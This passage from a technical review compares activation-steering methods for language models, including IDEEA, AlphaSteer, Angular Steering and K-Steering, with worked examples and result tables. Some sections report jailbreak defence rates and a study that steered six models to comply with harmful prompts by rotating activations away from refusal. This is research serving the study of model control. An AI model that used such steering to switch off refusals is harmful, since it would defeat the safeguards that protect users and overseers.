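Even a perfect gate can't repair failures that need corrections in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes much of the unreliability of fixed steering to this problem. For many behaviours, the differences between paired training examples point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, leaving a short vector.

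### One line of motion or several

Huang contrasts two ways of using a subspace to build the displacement δ that an edit adds to the activation:

δ = αPv

δ = B·a(h)

The edit αPv uses P to project a fixed vector v into a subspace, then scales the result by α. Pv is one vector however large the subspace is, so the edit moves every input along the same line, even if a gate varies α. The edit B·a(h) can move different inputs in different directions, because it computes the coefficients a(h) from the activation h. It uses them to combine the columns of B, which are perpendicular unit vectors. If the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the edit can move one input by (2, 0, 0) and another by (0, −1, 0). Two papers that report edits of similar rank may therefore be testing different hypotheses.

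An edit of the form B·a(h) can move different inputs in different directions and still be global and linear. Projection adds −QQᵀh, so B = Q and the coefficients a(h) are −Qᵀh. For example, projecting out the first two coordinates moves (5, 0, 5) by (−5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 5) by (0, −5, 0). Other edits, such as the projections that Cheraghian and colleagues composed for each image, compute the coefficients with a rule that no fixed matrix can reproduce.

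### Choosing among matched directions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, keep a small set of directions for each attention head and choose one according to the head's current activation. Applied to truthfulness, the method works as follows:

1. Record each head's activations on true and false answers, and keep the heads where a linear probe separates the two best.
2. In each of these heads, use k-means to sort the true activations into n clusters and the false ones into another n.
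3. Pair each false cluster with a different true cluster. The vector from one centre to the other gives a direction for each pair. Among all n! possible pairings, keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity.
4. When the model runs, choose one of the n directions and add a multiple of it. The "nearest-cluster" version uses the direction belonging to the closest cluster. The "min-perp" version uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to preserve what the activation already represents.

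Suppose the false clusters are centred on (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the true ones on (1, 3) and (5, 3). Pairing each false cluster with the nearest true one gives the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The other pairing gives (5, 3) and (−5, 3), with a similarity of about −0.5, so IDEEA keeps the first. Because this rule favours directions that are nearly parallel, IDEEA looks for local variations on a common shift rather than unrelated corrections.

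The main test used TruthfulQA. Two judge models rated whether each answer was truthful and informative. Informativeness was included because a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The table gives the product of the two rates, averaged over five splits of the test questions. In each split, Wang and colleagues chose the settings using 80% of the questions and scored answers to the other 20%. ITI adds a single difference in means to each selected head, and SEA applies fixed projections to the residual stream.

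| Model | No edit | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 ± 0.037 | 0.509 ± 0.069 | 0.873 ± 0.041 | 0.785 ± 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 ± 0.045 | 0.752 ± 0.044 | 0.835 ± 0.037 | 0.792 ± 0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 ± 0.037 | 0.810 ± 0.024 | 0.785 ± 0.053 | 0.798 ± 0.028 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 ± 0.037 | 0.681 ± 0.072 | 0.727 ± 0.038 | 0.815 ± 0.031 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 ± 0.059 | 0.770 ± 0.032 | 0.749 ± 0.047 | 0.749 ± 0.030 |
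| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 ± 0.043 | 0.463 ± 0.040 | 0.271 ± 0.041 | 0.572 ± 0.023 |

Min-perp raised the score by an average of 34.2% of its starting value, compared with 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. Much of that lead comes from Gemma2 2B, where the starting score was very low. On the other five models, the average gain was about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Nearest-cluster gained 28.5% on average and beat all the fixed methods on Mistral 7B and Gemma2 9B, where min-perp did not.

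ITI is the closest control because it edits heads in the same way but with only one direction, and it was tuned with the same search over strengths and numbers of heads. Min-perp beat ITI by 4 to 28 points on four models and trailed it by one or two points on the other two. This is fair evidence that one difference in means per head is too restrictive. It is weaker evidence against fixed edits in general, since SEA scored higher than every other method on two models.

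Wang and colleagues suggest that steering along a single direction tends to make a model refuse, and that choosing among directions lets it stay on topic. In Llama2 7B, min-perp cut refusals from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%, but SEA, which applies the same projections to every input, cut them to 7.6%. ITI also lowered refusals, to 30.6%, although more answers were uninformative than before the edit.

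Giving each activation more directions to choose from did not by itself improve results. When Wang and colleagues let each activation combine its nearest true cluster with its nearest false one, in any pairing, scores were lower than with the nearest-cluster method on all six models, by 3.3 points on average. IDEEA's nearest-cluster method also did worse than a fixed edit on toxic prompts, making 84.7% of Llama3 8B's responses safe, compared with 91.7% for a single fixed feature from a sparse autoencoder.

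### A matrix that leaves harmless inputs alone

*AlphaSteer* replaces the fixed refusal vector with a learned matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

The aim is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Fitting the matrix takes two steps:

1. Collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions along which they have almost no component. These directions approximate the null space of the harmless activations. Let P be the projection onto them.
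2. Set Δ = MP, and choose M by regularised least squares so that Δh ≈ r for harmful prompts.

For a harmless prompt, Ph is nearly zero, so Δh is too. Suppose harmless activations all lie on the first axis, such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a harmful prompt gives (4, 2). The edit Δh = 0.5·h₂·r, where h₂ is the second coordinate of h, leaves the harmless activations unchanged and adds r to the harmful one.

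AlphaSteer is a global linear edit, because I + λΔ is the same matrix for every input. An edit can therefore treat harmful and harmless prompts very differently without a gate or any nonlinear step. It is also simpler than it looks. The target is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, so the least-squares solution has rank 1 and Δ = rwᵀ for some vector w. The edit becomes

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

so every input moves along r, by an amount that depends linearly on h. In Huang's terms this is one line of motion, and it has nearly the same form as the edit that used a separate harm direction to correct all four requests in the refusal example.

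The researchers tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak. The utility score averages two mathematics tests, an instruction-following test and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answers.

| Model | Attacks stopped: no edit | Fixed r | AlphaSteer | Utility: no edit | Fixed r | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
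| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Adding r to every input stopped slightly more attacks but made the models nearly useless. A weaker fixed vector would have done less damage. However, across the strengths tested, utility fell as other steering methods stopped more attacks, while it hardly changed with AlphaSteer.

The null-space constraint works only if harmful prompts differ from harmless ones along directions that harmless prompts barely use. Luo and colleagues applied the same idea to attention queries, removing the parts of a steering vector that lay along the main directions of variation in the keys. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variance preserved performance on other tasks but eliminated most of the steering effect, because the behaviour and the model's ordinary abilities used largely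 the same directions.

### Rotation within a plane

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane and leaves the component perpendicular to it unchanged. One axis, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction for refusal. The other, b₂, captures most of the variation in that direction from layer to layer.

Rotating every activation by the same angle is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so it is a global linear edit. Rotating every activation to the same final angle θ is not. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, this edit is

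h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

With θ = 90°, activations with plane coordinates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both end at (0, 5), whereas a linear map would send them to opposite points. The edit moves the first activation by (−3, 1) and the second by (3, 9), so both the direction and the size of the correction depend on the activation. An adaptive version uses a gate to rotate only activations with a positive component along b₁.

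Vu and Nguyen compared how well the adaptive version and ordinary steering made six models comply with 104 harmful prompts. After they tuned the steering strengths, both edits produced harmful replies equally often according to one classifier, at rates from 63% to 88% depending on the model. According to a second classifier, the counts for the two edits differed by at most two prompts. The similarity is unsurprising because these models normalise the length of an activation before each attention and MLP block, so adding a vector mainly changes the activation's angle. The practical advantage of rotation is that researchers tune a single angle between 0° and 360° instead of an unbounded coefficient for each layer.

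Letting the plane depend on the input made the edit less stable. Vu and Nguyen tried rotating activations in a plane spanned by the refusal direction and the current activation, and measured the perplexity of the generated text at angles around the full circle. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest perplexity was 33.5 with this plane and 2.7 with the fixed one, compared with 2.6 without an edit. The fixed plane had the lower maximum in all six models. Vu and Nguyen suggest that a plane containing the activation also contains unrelated features, which the rotation disturbs.

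### Following the gradient of a nonlinear classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, derive the direction from a small neural network. Their method, K-Steering, trains a network with two hidden layers to recognise K behaviours from an activation. Let L be the network's average score for the behaviours to avoid minus its average score for the desired ones. The edit moves the activation in the direction that lowers L fastest:

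h′ = h − α∇L(h)

For a linear classifier, the gradient ∇L is the same everywhere, so the edit adds a fixed vector. For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient can differ between inputs. Suppose the desired behaviour's score is the product of two coordinates, as in the earlier example of a label that depends on matching signs. The score then rises fastest at (h₁, h₂) in the direction (h₂, h₁). With α = 1, the edit adds (−1, 2) to the activation (2, −1) and (1, −2) to the activation (−2, 1), raising both scores from −2 to 1. These two corrections are exact opposites, so no fixed vector could make both.

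K-Steering's network uses units that output zero for negative inputs, so activation space divides into regions where the network's gradient is constant. A single step therefore applies one of a large set of fixed vectors. Repeated steps recompute the gradient as the activation moves, so the computation required grows with the number of steps.

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, not on hallucination or sycophancy. For each method, they searched for the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. They then measured how much each edit raised the probability that a classifier on the model's last layer assigned to the target behaviours. K-Steering beat difference-in-means vectors in 14 of 15 settings, which differed in the model, the dataset and the number of behaviours combined.

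That classifier had the same design as the one that guided the edit, so the two may make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore asked a language model to judge the text for the combination of behaviours in each setting on which the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. K-Steering won 10 of these 15 comparisons. If the two methods were equally likely to win each one, it would win at least 10 about 15% of the time. With three behaviours at once, where interference between added vectors should matter most, it won only two of five. When both methods edited every layer, neither was clearly better.

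Newer methods replace the classifier with kernels. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calculates the correction from an activation's position relative to two sets of reference examples. Its reported results match or exceed those of existing methods on jailbreaking and on controlling image style. *Curveball Steering* (2026) moves activations along curved paths and improves on linear edits most where the activation space is strongly curved. Curvature varies with the concept, so a nonlinear edit may be worth the extra computation for some behaviours but not others. The largest models in those tests had 4 billion parameters.

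### How far a linear prediction holds

Because later layers are nonlinear, doubling α need not double the effect of adding αv. The 2026 essay *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* measures how soon proportionality fails. It approximates the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, by

L(h + αv) ≈ L(h) + aα + bα²/2 + cα³/6

where a is the slope of the loss along v, b its curvature and c its third derivative. The linearity radius is the largest α for which

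|b|α²/2 + |c|α³/6 ≤ τ|a|α

with a tolerance τ of 0.5 by default. Suppose a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6. At α = 0.5, the linear term is 1 and the other two add up to 0.5, so this is exactly the radius. At α = 1, the linear term predicts a change of 2, but the full formula gives 4.5.

The essay compares this radius with direct measurements in eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. The correlation between the predicted and measured limits ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models. At α = 1, a common choice, the linear prediction failed on a median of 92% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a range of 52% to 100%.

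A strong edit can still work outside this radius. In a test of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, the standard strength was 3 to 54 times the radius, depending on the tolerance, and it succeeded while keeping the model's other abilities above the required level. Strengths set by the radius removed less of the knowledge and damaged those abilities too much. The formula is a poor way to choose a strength for that task, but it does show that a strong edit's success is weak evidence that v carries the behaviour and that more of v produces proportionally more of it.

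The radius also varies between inputs, so a fixed vector can have very different effects on two inputs even if the failure has only one direction. In that case, adjusting the strength for each input may be enough. In a test of personality traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, strengths set from the radius beat the strongest fixed strength on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts according to one judge model, and for 29 and 21 according to two others. The test did not compare them with the best fixed strength. *RealControlBench* (2026) derives a similar approximation and concludes that researchers need to test a range of strengths, because the effects of small edits don't reliably predict those of large ones.

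### Where the gains come from

An edit that adapts to the input usually differs in several other ways from the fixed edit it is compared with, and any of these differences could explain a better result.

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the direction for each input | Use the same set of directions, but give each input the one chosen for another input |
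| More directions or parameters | Fit a global linear edit of equal rank to the same examples |
| Better tuning | Try equally many settings for both edits and score them on held-out inputs |
| A larger edit | Match how far both edits move and rotate each activation |

None of the comparisons above includes the shuffling test in the first row. The comparison between IDEEA and ITI comes closest, but IDEEA has more directions, and Wang and colleagues tried five cluster counts for each combination of the other settings. Scoring on held-out questions limits the benefit of that extra search but does not remove it.

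Extra parameters don't seem to be necessary for good results. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with DSAS, their per-token gate on a fixed edit, and DSAS offered a better trade-off in all three models they tested. AlphaSteer's matrix has rank 1, so it also adds a fixed direction with a variable strength. Its strength has no upper limit, while a DSAS gate never exceeds 1.

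In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) edit at most 100 single entries of a model's activations, multiplying each by its own constant. They call the edit adaptive because larger entries change more, but the constants are the same for every input, so this is another global linear edit. It outperformed methods that change hundreds or thousands of entries. In one example, Llama 2 7B answered 70.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly without an edit, 73.7% with an input-dependent edit to whole blocks, and 74.5% with an edit to a single entry of one attention head. The researchers had tried about 32 entries in that head, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

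Rotation and well-tuned steering gave nearly identical results, which shows that tuning accounts for some apparent differences between methods. Edit size can also account for differences, and is easier to overlook. IDEEA's two example directions, (1, 3) and (−1, 3), average to (0, 3), which is shorter than either. Unless researchers rescale the vectors, the input-dependent edit moves activations further than the averaged edit at the same nominal strength. K-Steering removes a behaviour by reversing the component along the gradient, which moves the activation twice as far as deleting that component by projection would. This method beat ordinary projection on six of ten debating styles but on none of the six tones.

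In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) applied six editing rules with the same direction in seven models. To control for size, they adjusted each rule until the edited activations had the same average cosine similarity with that direction. Probes given only an activation's direction detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

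Activation length still affected text quality. When a strong edit rotated activations far towards the target, letting them grow by up to 20% instead of holding their length constant lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the target behaviour. Two edits can therefore look equally effective on the behaviour but differ in side effects only because one preserves length, so a fair test of input-dependence has to match both angle and length.
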